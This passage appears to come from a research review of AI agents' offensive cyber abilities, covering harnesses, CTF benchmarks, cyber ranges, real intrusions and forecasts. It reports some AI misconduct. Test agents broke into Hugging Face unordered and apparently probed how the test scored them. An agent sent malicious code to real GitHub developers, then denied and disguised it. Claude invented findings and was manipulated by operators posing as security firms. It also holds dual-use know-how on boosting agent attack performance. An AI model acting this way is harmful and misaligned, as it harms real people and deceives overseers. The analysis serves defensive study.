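Engineers can also add a layer between a general model and the network. In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) built 40 simulated company networks with 22 to 50 machines each. Each network had 2 to 48 key assets, such as a sensitive database or control of an important machine. An agent had five attempts at each network, each lasting up to 75 minutes. The study counted a network as solved if any attempt reached at least one asset.

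The best existing set-up was Claude Sonnet 4 typing commands directly, with a prompt that the researchers wrote with an expert at a leading AI company. It solved three networks. Depending on the model and the network, 47% to 90% of the actions taken by agents that typed commands directly were irrelevant to the goal, and the agents often got the relevant steps wrong. Their command history also grew so long that it probably made planning harder.

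In Incalmo the model no longer types commands. It chooses among five broad tasks, and ordinary software written by the researchers carries them out. Other components keep a record of the network that the model can consult and suggest where to go next. With this layer, the same model solved 37 of the 40 networks. The researchers then changed one thing at a time:

| Set-up | Networks tested | Networks solved |
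|---|---|---|
| Direct commands with an expert's prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 | 40 | 3 |
| Full Incalmo, Claude Sonnet 4 | 40 | 37 |
| Full Incalmo, ten different models | 10 | 6 to 9, depending on the model |
| 19 small actions instead of the five broad tasks, ten models | 10 | 0 with every model |
| Models carrying out all five tasks themselves, Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 3 | 0 |

The choice of model mattered little once the layer was in place. With the layer, even Claude Haiku 3.5, a small and cheap model, did well on networks where larger models had failed without it.

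In the fourth row, the 19 small actions came from the same library that the full system uses, so the models had working tools for each step and still solved nothing. The layer must therefore have helped by shortening the plan as well as by preventing faulty commands, since a model that picks one broad task instead of a dozen small actions has far fewer chances to make a mistake.

Incalmo is about 8,000 lines of task-specific engineering, but the task it was built for covers a whole family of networks. The researchers didn't rewrite the software for each layout, so an engineer's work on one network carried over to the next. Estimates of the human labour an automated operation needs can therefore spread the work of building Incalmo over every network it works on. The software handles only flaws that people already know about, and an engineer or another agent would have to add anything new.

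An attempt could also count as a success without reaching every asset. Incalmo succeeded in all five attempts on 28 networks but reached every asset on only nine. None of the networks had defenders.

### What $36 of computing can add

An attacker who cannot write 8,000 lines of software can still buy computing time. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested how much a small computing budget would improve an agent without help from experts or a stronger model. They used Qwen2.5-Coder, a public model with 32 billion weights, and capped the budget at eight hours on one high-end AI chip, or less than $36 of computing time.

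The main test was InterCode-CTF, a set of capture-the-flag exercises from a competition for high-school students. Players solve a security puzzle to find a hidden piece of text, the flag. The agent solved 58% of 36 test exercises in a single attempt. The budget raised this score by more than 40% in relative terms, to at least 81%.

Most of that improvement came from repeated attempts. With ten attempts at each exercise and no other change, the agent failed an average of 7.0 of the 36. When it also rewrote its prompt after each failure, it failed 6.7. Rewriting the prompt helped the agent find solutions sooner in the middle of the range of attempts, but this advantage had almost disappeared by the tenth.

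Wei and colleagues also trained the model on 33 of its own successful attempts at other exercises from the same set. They report that it then did better on the test exercises too, but their breakdown of failures shows more failed exercises on average after the training (16.8) than before (16.2). The practice and test exercises came from one competition, so even a clear gain would only show transfer within a family of tasks.

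Extra steps helped much less on hard exercises. Increasing the number of steps per attempt from 10 to 30 raised the average number solved from 17.3 to 20.9 of the 36 school exercises, but only from 2.0 to 2.5 of the 40 in Cybench, a benchmark drawn from more difficult contests. The extra steps made an ability the model already had more reliable, much as reinforcement learning did in several of the mathematics experiments, but they did not enable a model that failed at professional-level problems to solve them.

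Retrying also requires a target that can be reset. Someone examining a copy of a program on their own computer can start again as often as they like. A live network may lock an account or alert its owner after a few failures, so an attacker there has to make the improvements in advance, which Wei and colleagues found took more resources.

### Plain agents catch up on short exercises

Researchers had earlier tested both specialised and plain agents on InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 exercises. GPT-4 solved 40 of them when the benchmark was released in 2023. In 2024 Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 1.0 solved 24 of 81. Later that year EnIGMA, a specialised harness that gave the model interactive security tools, solved 72 of 100, and its makers credited the harness's design.

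In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (December 2024), Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues at the non-profit Palisade Research reported that a much simpler agent solved 81 of 85 challenges. They had the model write down its reasoning before each command and make a plan partway through. They also installed standard security programs and allowed 30 steps and up to five attempts.

The comparison slightly favors the plain agent. Palisade dropped 15 exercises, most of them because they depended on websites the agent could not reach. If all 72 of EnIGMA's successes were among the remaining 85, it scored 85% on them, and the real gap may be 10 points instead of 23. The plain agent scored higher in either case, so the interactive tools were not necessary.

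Palisade's "plain" agent still took several weeks of redesign, during which its score rose gradually. No single feature accounted for the result, since the agent solved 78 exercises without the planning step and 78 without the extra programs. Replacing the model that wrote the reasoning and commands with a smaller one had a larger effect, reducing the number of exercises solved by ten.

Some of the answers may have been in the training data. An agent running on an older model occasionally submitted a flag from a different exercise, one it had no way of finding. When the researchers told an agent to submit flags without solving anything, it got nine exercises right, although seven of these could be solved in a step or two. Memorized answers could have raised the scores of both kinds of harness, so this possibility weakens claims about the agents' skill more than claims about the effect of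 engineering the harness.

New exercises reduce that problem. In March 2025 Palisade and the training company Hack The Box ran two live contests in which AI agents competed with people, which Petrov and Volkov (2025) describe in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*. The entries differed enormously in how much work had gone into them:

| Agent | Human work on the agent | First contest (20 challenges) | Second contest (62 challenges) |
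|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | Custom harness, about 500 hours | 19 | 20 |
| Imperturbable | Existing agents adapted in 17 hours | 19 | Did not enter |
| Claude Code | Anthropic's coding agent with a prompt for such contests | 19 | 5 |
| Palisade's 2024 agent | Design from the InterCode-CTF work | 14 | 2 |

In the first contest, an agent that took 500 hours to engineer solved no more challenges than one that relied on a prompt. But the contest was too easy to separate the best agents. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), by the makers of CAI, makes the same point and notes that only speed determined their ranking. CAI found its last flag half an hour before the next AI team. Claude kept up with the fastest human team for about 17 minutes, and Anthropic attributes some of Claude's speed in the contest to running several copies at once on different challenges.

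The second contest was harder, and the custom harness, CAI, solved four times as many challenges as Claude Code. Petrov and Volkov explain that their Claude Code set-up could not interact properly with other machines, which about two thirds of the challenges required. If that explanation is right, much of CAI's lead came from a connection that any competent engineer could have added, and very little of it required 500 hours of security expertise. This is untested, because nobody entered Claude Code with the connection in place.

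### RAND's two studies

The research organisation RAND has since tested people using AI, and AI on its own, on the same challenges. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report a randomised trial with 157 people, run between September 2025 and January 2026. Half had chatbots such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and half had no AI. Both groups worked on three sequences of linked challenges, each leading from a first foothold to a final goal.

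The chatbots made little measurable difference. On the easiest sequence, completion rates with AI were 18 percentage points higher for novices and 5 points higher for technically trained participants, but the differences in completion were generally too small to rule out chance. Nearly all participants failed the harder sequences, with or without AI. Refusals also hindered participants who had AI. Half of them had a request refused at least once, and many of those had to rephrase it three or more times.

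After that trial, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, to assess AI capabilities as of April 2026 (*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). Claude Code solved every challenge in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. The human participants had been given eight hours. The prompts contained no useful security knowledge, and a person was present mainly to deal with unresponsive programs.

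This is the clearest case of a general agent doing what once required a specialist. Anthropic built the harness for programming, and RAND added almost nothing to it. The setup required little more human work per task than a bare task description would.

Comparing the two studies does not show how much of the change was due to better models, because the setup also changed. The chatbot became an agent that could run commands itself, and no person had to understand and apply its advice. RAND could separate these effects by giving the 2025 models the same agent harness, or by giving new participants the 2026 models as chatbots. In one run, a model also found and used progress that a different model had left on the target. Sperisen and colleagues treat this as a warning about half-repaired systems, but it is also a reason not to count that run's success as fully independent.

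### Which advantages general agents have removed

Specialised tools for short exercises have lost most of their value. A plain agent superseded EnIGMA's interactive tools within months, and an off-the-shelf coding agent matched a harness that took 500 hours to build on the easier of Palisade's contests. Security advice in the prompt, which a capable person once had to write, was unnecessary for RAND's challenges in 2026.

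It is unclear whether newer models still need Incalmo's layer. The newest models Singer and colleagues tested were Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025. Opus 4.6 completed RAND's linked challenges without any such layer, so newer models can evidently follow a plan for longer. But those challenges were a different test, and a fair comparison would run a 2026 model on Singer and colleagues' 40 networks with and without the layer. If the gap between the two results shrank from 34 networks to five, most of that engineering would have become redundant.

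Human direction still mattered a good deal in late 2025. Wiz's *AI Agents vs Humans* reports a test of Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on ten web challenges modelled on flaws in real companies. The agents were proficient when told where to look and did worse when they had to choose their own targets. SC Media, a trade publication, adds that the agents tended to repeat methods that had already failed, while people were better at changing their approach. Wiz has an interest in the subject because it sells security products, but the finding agrees with Irregular's account of weak strategy from about the same time.

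A better harness may supply some of that direction. Gray Swan's *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals* argues that many agent failures on complex tasks come from the software around the agents. Its evidence comes from an agent with a specialised harness, so it supports the view that engineering still helps on complicated targets.

The AI Cyber Challenge systems still have the advantage that they can search millions of lines of code without supervision, prove that a flaw is real and propose a tested repair, at a known cost per success. Even a general agent that solves individual exercises equally well would need somebody to organise the work at that scale.

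### Trained for, or a by-product of coding

A general agent that solves security challenges without security advice may be transferring skills from other tasks, or its developer may have trained it on similar challenges.

Some coding skill probably carries over to cyber tasks, because debugging and finding security flaws both require understanding what a program does, as opposed to what its author intended. In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue that general reasoning and the ability to write code are the main source of cyber risk. They think removing examples of attacks from the training data would achieve little, because a capable model could work out an attack on software it had never seen.

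Their own survey of benchmarks shows that transfer was incomplete. The best agents they list scored 79% on SWE-bench Verified, which consists of ordinary software bugs, but only 22% on SEC-bench, where the bugs are security flaws, and 29% on CyberGym, where the agent has to demonstrate a flaw in a large project. SEC-bench and CyberGym may just be harder tests. A skilled human programmer without security training would probably also do worse on them, but nobody has measured by how much.

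AI systems are also easy to train for security. Whether a system has captured a flag can be checked exactly and automatically, as reinforcement learning requires, and according to Petrov and Volkov, people organise hundreds of capture-the-flag contests every year. A developer could find practice material far more easily than in law or accounting.

It is hard to tell from scores alone why models have improved on Irregular's private challenges. Their success rate on the hardest group was near zero until mid-2025 and about 60% by late autumn. Irregular keeps the challenges secret, so the models are unlikely to have memorised the answers, but they may have been trained on similar problems. Irregular credits a combination of better reasoning, training data and harnesses, and does not estimate how much each contributed.

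In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, which it described as the first model it had directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic, by contrast, said in April 2026 that it had not explicitly trained Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted-access model, for its strong offensive abilities. It attributed them to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

Both statements can be true, since two companies may reach the same skill by different routes, but neither establishes where the skill came from. OpenAI's statement establishes that it trained GPT-5.3-Codex on security, but the model was also better at programming than its predecessors, and OpenAI has not published a comparison with the same model without the security training. The meaning of Anthropic's statement depends on what "explicitly" excludes. Ordinary collections of software bugs contain security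 flaws, and the public web contains solutions to old capture-the-flag exercises, so a model can get a good deal of security practice from both without anyone intending to teach it.

Outsiders can't tell whether a model's security skills were trained deliberately or arose as a by-product, because they see neither the training data nor the list of RL environments, and the finished model behaves the same either way. The companies also have reasons to prefer their own accounts, though that doesn't make either account false. A developer that calls the skill a by-product doesn't have to defend a decision to create it, while one that advertises security training is promoting a product that defenders may want to buy.

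Public experiments provide only indirect evidence about Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview. Xi and colleagues trained small agents and found that improvement in one environment carried over weakly to others. This is only limited evidence that Anthropic's account requires an unusual amount of transfer, because shopping websites and household chores have much less in common than fixing a bug and finding one, and Mythos Preview is far larger than the models they trained.

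A laboratory with open training data could properly test whether hacking skill comes from general programming training. It would train two copies of a model on the same amount of programming work, with every security flaw and contest exercise removed from one copy's data, and test both on new security challenges. If the copies scored about equally, any company that trains a model to program well should expect it to be capable at hacking too. If the filtered copy did much worse, a developer could limit hacking skill by leaving that material out of the training data.

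## Whether cyber test results carry over to real networks

Skill at security exercises matters mainly if it carries over to real networks. By December 2026, agents had taken over several simulated networks, including a well-secured one, and had broken into a few real organisations. There is much less evidence on how they perform against people trying to detect and stop them.

### How a test differs from a real target

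Most of the larger tests take place on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attack and defence. They differ from real targets in ways that mostly make the agent look better than it is:

| Difference | On a typical range | On a real network | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active defenders | Nobody responds | Staff and software may shut the intruder out | Overstates ability |
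| Irrelevant detail | A few dozen machines, many of them on the route | Up to thousands, most of no use to the intruder | Usually overstates ability |
| Goal | The testers state it exactly | The intruder may have to find out what is worth taking | Overstates ability |
| Noise | Failed attempts cost nothing | Failed attempts may set off an alarm | Overstates ability if anyone watches the alarms |
| Solvability | The designers made sure that a route exists | There may be no route the intruder can find | Overstates success against a chosen target |

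Noise matters most in long operations. If each action had a 1% chance of alerting a defender, an agent that took 300 actions would finish unnoticed only about 5% of the time (0.99^300). A test range without alarms would not penalize the agent for this noise.

Some of these effects depend on what the attacker wants. A spy agency that needs documents from one particular ministry faces all five difficulties. A criminal gang that will extort money from anyone can try hundreds of companies, so it hardly matters that most of them have no easy way in. A large network also contains more forgotten machines, which helps an intruder who will accept any opening.

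Many ranges also give the agent access to the network from the start, which skips the hardest part for some attackers. According to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre found that 88% of incidents at large organisations began through a public-facing application, a phishing message, a misused account or a remote-access service. A range without simulated staff cannot test whether an agent could deceive employees.

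Other features of the tests understate what agents can do. Testers limit the computing budget and often use a simple harness, whereas an attacker may spend more and build a better one. Real networks can also be less secure than a range designer would think realistic. The NCSC's report describes outdated systems that were never meant to be on the internet, and security specialists told ITPro that default passwords are still a common problem.

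AISI has tested several leading models on a working copy of its own systems, where nobody had planted any flaws. All the models found flaws worth fixing. They can therefore find flaws in a system that isn't guaranteed to have any, although finding a flaw is only one step towards taking over a network.

### A company network and an industrial one

AISI's 32-step exercise, a cyber range called The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

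Mythos Preview could not finish AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which represents an industrial site with computer-controlled equipment. The model got stuck on the parts that consist of ordinary computer systems, so the result shows little about whether its abilities transfer from office networks to industrial equipment. It does show that a model able to finish one company network can still fail on the same kind of systems elsewhere.

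A month later, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the model finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. These rates are rough, since a model that succeeds three times in ten could have a true success rate from about 7% to 65%.

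AI systems may have improved on both ranges at once because their general ability improved or because they had more training on security exercises. With only one network of each kind, it is also impossible to tell whether Cooling Tower was harder because it was industrial or because its designers happened to include a difficult step.

A better test of transfer would use several networks of each kind. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) partly does this, with eight simulated company networks containing 156 internal machines, and 110 flaws in 15 real web applications. It tested six AI systems with matched prompts and budgets, and its test environments are open so that other researchers can repeat the tests. Because all eight networks imitate companies, researchers can use them to test whether skill carries over between company networks, but not whether it extends to industrial ones.

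Short tasks are an imperfect guide to performance on ranges. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, with earlier commercial models. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on short tasks but only matched the older Opus 4.5 on the ranges. AISI has few ranges, so it treats the range comparison as weaker evidence. It also notes that when a model stalls, one cannot tell from the score whether it lacked the skill for the next step or had lost track of its plan.

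Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* argues that single-task tests underestimate the risk of real operations because they do not show whether a model can link the steps of an operation. But if a model cannot link them, these tests overestimate its ability to carry out a whole operation.

### A hardened network with no planted route

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and expected that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The range imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC helped review its defences. The designers planned no route through the network, so they did not know whether one existed.

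AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports that both models solved Zero Energy in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11. GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run ended early because of an unrelated technical fault.

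Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI gave the agents only an objective and a computer with standard security tools. The agents formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired tools when needed. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

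Sol's failure is as informative as Astra's success because Sol's near-perfect result on a weakly defended network did not carry over to a well-secured one. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that Sol had nearly completed the weakly defended network, The Last Ones, in AISI's tests that summer. Astra may eventually fail in a similar way on another network. Its 23 successes show that it is reliable on Zero Energy, but they are evidence from only one network when judging transfer.

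Zero Energy was also easier than AISI intended. A configuration error let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines, although they still had no login details. AISI had switched off a Windows security feature that did not work well on simulated machines and had disabled the models' safeguards against misuse. The network ran automatic protection on its machines, but no security team, human or AI, responded to alerts. It was small and had no cloud services, no real users and none of the old equipment most companies accumulate.

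Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the range may still be more secure than many live company networks. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* also quotes his warning against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. Both points seem right. A serious objection to the earlier ranges was that they guaranteed a route existed. Zero Energy removed that guarantee, but it left open how well AI would perform against active defenders.

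### Ranges with defenders

After their tests of Claude Code, Sperisen and colleagues at RAND called for evaluations with active defenders. One attempt at this is *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), in which AI agents attack simulated networks while other AI agents defend them.

Without defenders, the attacking agents succeeded between 41% and 100% of the time, depending on the cyber range. The researchers then had Claude Opus 4.6 defend two networks. On the network modelled on military intelligence, Claude contained the attack completely within 48 minutes, and the attacker took none of the 15 machines. On the company network, the attacker got in but needed three times as long and took 45% fewer machines.

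These results confirm that undefended ranges can greatly overstate ability, but they don't provide a correction for other tests, because across just two networks the effect ranged from total failure to a delay. An AI defender may also respond faster than a human team, and it probably has less legitimate activity to sort through on a range than it would in a real company.

Defence also depends on transfer. The researchers gave all the defending agents the same general instructions, which they had not adapted to either network. They attribute the weaker result on the company network to this lack of preparation and suggest writing specialised instructions for each model. If they are right, a company that wants an AI defender will have to do some task-specific engineering, which an attacker may not need to do.

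These experiments also predate the strongest AI attackers. Nobody has published a test of GPT-6.2 Astra against a skilled human security team, although AISI said in April that it would build cyber ranges with monitoring and real-time response.

### Agents and professionals on a university network

Live networks contain irrelevant detail that cyber ranges lack. In a Stanford-led study, *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) compared ten professionals with AI agents on a large university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines. Everyone had the same type of computer and a student-level account, and was asked to find and report security flaws. The university had agreed to the test and fixed the flaws afterwards.

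The researchers counted up to ten hours of work for each participant. They scored every finding on its technical complexity and on how much damage it could do, so a single difficult flaw could be worth more than several minor ones. The best professional scored 111.4 and the weakest 25.4. The agents' results depended heavily on the harness:

| Harness | Model | Confirmed findings | Score | Professionals beaten |
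|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS | Several from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | 9 | 95.2 | 9 of 10 |
| ARTEMIS | GPT-5 | 6 | 53.2 | 5 of 10 |
| Codex | GPT-5 | 4 | 38.6 | 2 of 10 |
| CyAgent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 | 23.6 | None |
| CyAgent | GPT-5 | 4 | 19.4 | None |
| Incalmo | GPT-5 | 0 | None | None |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 (refused) | None | None |
| MAPTA | GPT-5 | 0 (refused) | None | None |

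ARTEMIS is the researchers' own harness for security work. A supervising model keeps a task list and notes, starts other agents with instructions written for their tasks, and passes their findings to a component that checks them. With GPT-5, ARTEMIS scored almost three times as high as CyAgent, a simpler security harness.

That difference did not show up on short exercises. On Cybench, GPT-5 solved 48.6% of the tasks in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in CyAgent, a gap that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. Someone comparing the two harnesses on Cybench alone would have concluded that the choice between them hardly mattered.

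Part of ARTEMIS's advantage on the live network came from working longer. Codex stopped in under 20 minutes and CyAgent in just under two hours, while ARTEMIS worked for 16 hours, of which the researchers counted ten. ARTEMIS's notes and summaries are general tools like those that helped models in the ARC-AGI-3 games, but its checking component and much of its design are specific to security. Lin and colleagues did not remove the parts one at a time, so the study cannot show how much of the gain required security expertise.

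Incalmo worked on nearly all of its developers' simulated networks, but on the real university network it stalled while still surveying the machines and found nothing. Lin and colleagues blame its rigid sequence of tasks. Incalmo ran on a different model and had a broader goal in the university test, so the two results are not directly comparable. Still, the failure suggests that purpose-built software that works across simulated networks may not work on a real one.

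Small differences in rank mean little, because each set-up ran only once and the scores in the middle of the ranking were close. ARTEMIS with GPT-5 scored 0.2 points higher than one professional, and Codex scored 0.4 points lower than another.

The agents and the professionals also missed different things. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw reachable through a remote screen in the browser, but ARTEMIS, which works through text commands, reported minor faults on the same system and moved on. The professionals gave up on an older server because its web page would not load in modern browsers, while ARTEMIS reached it from the command line and found a flaw. A test using only text or only screens would have given a misleading picture of either group.

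ARTEMIS also reported more false findings than the professionals. In one case, it mistook a web server's normal reply after a failed login for proof that it had logged in. In a real operation, somebody has to check every claim, and acting on a false one may alert the defenders.

To find out why ARTEMIS had missed some flaws, the researchers reran the GPT-5 version with hints about four of them. For each flaw, at least one level of hint led it to the answer. They conclude that its main difficulty was recognising where to look rather than carrying out the work, which matches what Wiz found on its web challenges.

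The study is closer to a real attack than any cyber range, except in how the network was defended. The university's IT staff knew about the test and allowed suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. The results show that agents could find flaws in a large, untidy network in 2025, but not whether defenders would have stopped them.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In real attacks, the defenders have not agreed to a test. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group, which it believes worked for the Chinese state, using Claude Code to spy on companies and government agencies. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them.

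Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. The human operators chose the targets, approved the move from studying a network to attacking it, and decided what data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and preparing a way in, and an operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result. The operators had also got Claude to take part by claiming to work for legitimate security firms.

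The group had built a framework that divided each operation into small tasks, gave them to several copies of Claude and kept track of progress. Specialised connections linked Claude to widely available security tools. Anthropic says the group mostly combined existing tools and developed few new ones. Nobody has published how long the framework took to build, but the group could reuse it on each new target, as Incalmo's developers reused theirs on their simulated networks.

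The 80–90% figure describes tactical work during the operations, so it probably excludes the time spent building the framework. It also does not show that Claude could have done the remaining 10–20% itself. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have passwords that did not work, so people had to check the results before using them.

The campaign is good evidence that an AI agent could do much of the work of real intrusions in 2025, given an experienced team and a prepared harness, but poor evidence that the agent could have run the campaign alone. Anthropic could see only what happened in Claude, so its estimate of how much of the work humans did may miss work the operators did elsewhere.

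### Intrusions that nobody ordered

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without any human direction. OpenAI was testing their hacking ability at the time. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. It concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test scored them.

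Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* appears to mention the same event, in which a swarm of agents kept up an intrusion for several days and crossed several security boundaries. Irregular adds that such an operation can take a human expert weeks or months.

Unlike in the espionage campaign, no operator chose this target or approved each stage. Nobody had meant the agents to attack Hugging Face, so presumably nobody had prepared them for its systems. This makes the incident stronger evidence of transfer to an unfamiliar real network than any cyber range result. But OpenAI had given the agents hacking tasks and the means to carry them out, so the incident does not show that a general agent would turn to hacking unprompted. The number of agents also matters, because hundreds of them can try far more approaches than the single agent in most tests.

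In one of AISI's tests, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 confused the test with the real world and submitted malicious code to a real software project on the code-sharing site GitHub. When another user pointed out that the code was malicious, the agent denied it, then replaced the code with a new version and claimed to have corrected a mistake. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent had considered it likely that GitHub was real, but had apparently decided that the developers were part of the exercise.

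AISI calls the behaviour possible, sustained and new. The agent moved from a simulated network to real people without further engineering, and it kept going after meeting resistance. However, an ordinary user of the site recognised the attack. The ranges do not test whether an agent can stay unnoticed, so this failure is a small piece of evidence about that ability.

### Successes without a count of failures

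Known intrusions cannot provide a success rate because the number of attempts is unknown. If ten AI-run intrusions become public in a year, attackers might have tried 20 times and succeeded in half of them, or tried 1,000 times and succeeded in 1%. The agents would be 50 times more reliable in the first case than in the second.

Anthropic published a rough number of targets for the espionage campaign along with the number of successes, which is unusual. But the group chose its own targets and may have picked organisations it expected to be vulnerable, so the success rate for 30 organisations chosen at random could be lower.

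Missing cases can also make AI systems look less capable than they are. An intruder who avoids detection does not appear in any report, so clumsy attacks are overrepresented in the public record. The intrusions by agents under test came to light partly because companies and institutes keep detailed logs of what their agents do, while criminals do not publish their logs.

News reports rarely make clear how much of an attack an AI system carried out. Engadget, for example, mentions an "AI-powered hack" that was followed by days of disruption to online services at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions. The phrase could describe an agent that ran the whole operation or a chatbot that wrote one deceptive email, and only the first would be evidence about autonomous agents.

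An authorised trial could supply the missing count. A group of organisations would let agents attack their live networks under supervision, without warning their security teams. Researchers would record every attempt, including those that failed or that defenders stopped. Testing the same agents on a cyber range first would show how well range scores predict results on the live networks.

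## How evidence on transfer changes forecasts of automated cyber operations

Nobody has counted how often AI agents fail against defended networks, so forecasters usually start from test scores, which are rising quickly, and decide how much to discount them. They discount the scores more if they think the results depend on training and harnesses tailored to the tests rather than on general skill. The right discount also depends on what is being forecast.

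### What counts as automation

The claim that AI will automate hacking can refer to three different events:

- **Assistance.** A person runs the operation and uses AI to write messages, look things up or fix code.
- **One automated stage.** An agent does one part by itself, such as finding flaws in a program, and a person decides what comes before and after.
- **A whole automated operation.** A person supplies at most a goal, and the agent does everything else against a target whose defenders are trying to stop it.

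Assisting a human operator requires little transfer because the operator supplies the knowledge of the target. AI systems already largely automate single stages of an operation, as in the 2025 espionage campaign. The closest public case to a whole automated operation is the break-in at Hugging Face, which no person ordered.

Published forecasting questions often mix these events. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, for example, asked about attacks on critical infrastructure in G20 countries before July 2026 in which AI played a substantial part. Its examples of a substantial part included both autonomous exploitation and AI-generated phishing messages, so a "yes" could have meant an attack without a human operator or one in which people used AI to write emails. The NCSC was more specific in 2025, when it judged that "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" were unlikely to be developed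 before 2027.

A forecast also has to specify a success rate and a kind of target. An agent that breaks into 2% of the companies it attacks would be good enough for a criminal gang but not for a spy agency that wants one ministry's files, so gangs could automate their operations years before spy agencies do.

### The argument for later dates

The case for expecting real operations to lag behind test scores has four premises and a conclusion:

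1. An operation combines many skills in a setting the system has not seen before.
2. Current systems do well mainly where somebody fitted the training or the harness to the task.
3. Fitting takes scarce human work.
4. There is no cheaper route to the same performance.
5. Therefore the automation of real operations will lag behind benchmark trends.

The first premise is mostly right. Golden Gate Institute's *AI Capability Levels* distinguishes narrow technical skills, which have clear goals and obvious tests of success, from broad agentic skills, which are open-ended and involve many kinds of information. A cyber operation needs both. But companies buy much of the same software, so a new network is largely a new arrangement of familiar parts. Attackers also have some control over how unfamiliar their targets are. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists advantages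 on both sides, including defenders' ability to shape the digital terrain and observe their own networks, and attackers' ability to choose whom to strike and when. A gang can pick networks like those on which its agent already does well, but a spy agency that needs access to a particular network cannot.

In 2025 there was good evidence for the second premise. Two specialised harnesses, Incalmo on simulated networks and ARTEMIS on a real one, did much better than simpler harnesses. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) adds that performance fell sharply in phases where the AI had little training data, such as reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), and in operations that required managing several processes at once.

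The 2026 results are evidence against the part of this premise about harnesses. Claude Code solved RAND's challenges without any security advice, and GPT-6 Astra took over the hardened Zero Energy network when given only an objective and standard tools. The part about training is still open because outsiders do not know how much these models were trained on security tasks.

Fitting an agent to an ordinary business can take months of skilled work, as the third premise says, but attackers can skip much of it. They need no permission, they don't have to agree with a customer on what counts as a correct answer, and they learn how the company has set up its systems during the intrusion. They can also reuse one harness on many targets. When a model needs extra training for a task, the Golden Gate Institute thinks a fairly modest amount of data is often enough, and gives 1,000 examples as an illustration.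 The scarcest skill is probably avoiding detection. Few tests cover it, and no automatic score identifies which of an attacker's actions raised the alarm.

The fourth premise is the weakest. An attacker can wait for the next general model, which may need less task-specific engineering. Models can also build and revise harnesses themselves, though with mixed results. And attackers can now get better performance by letting an agent work longer. AISI writes that a larger token budget used to make little difference because many models lost track of their progress or could not recover from mistakes. But in *More compute, more capability*, no model finished the 20-hour company network until it had a budget of at least 30 million tokens, and about 8% of the tasks in AISI's suite of short exercises required 10 million or more.

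AISI finds that extra computing power helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and helps little where feedback is weak or absent. An exercise on a test machine gives immediate feedback, but a defended network may give none until the defenders have shut the intruder out.

The argument for later dates therefore gives little reason to expect a long lag against poorly defended organisations, where an agent can retry, but a better reason to expect one against a particular organisation with an alert security team.

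### The argument for earlier dates

The opposing case is that general progress spills over into cyber operations:

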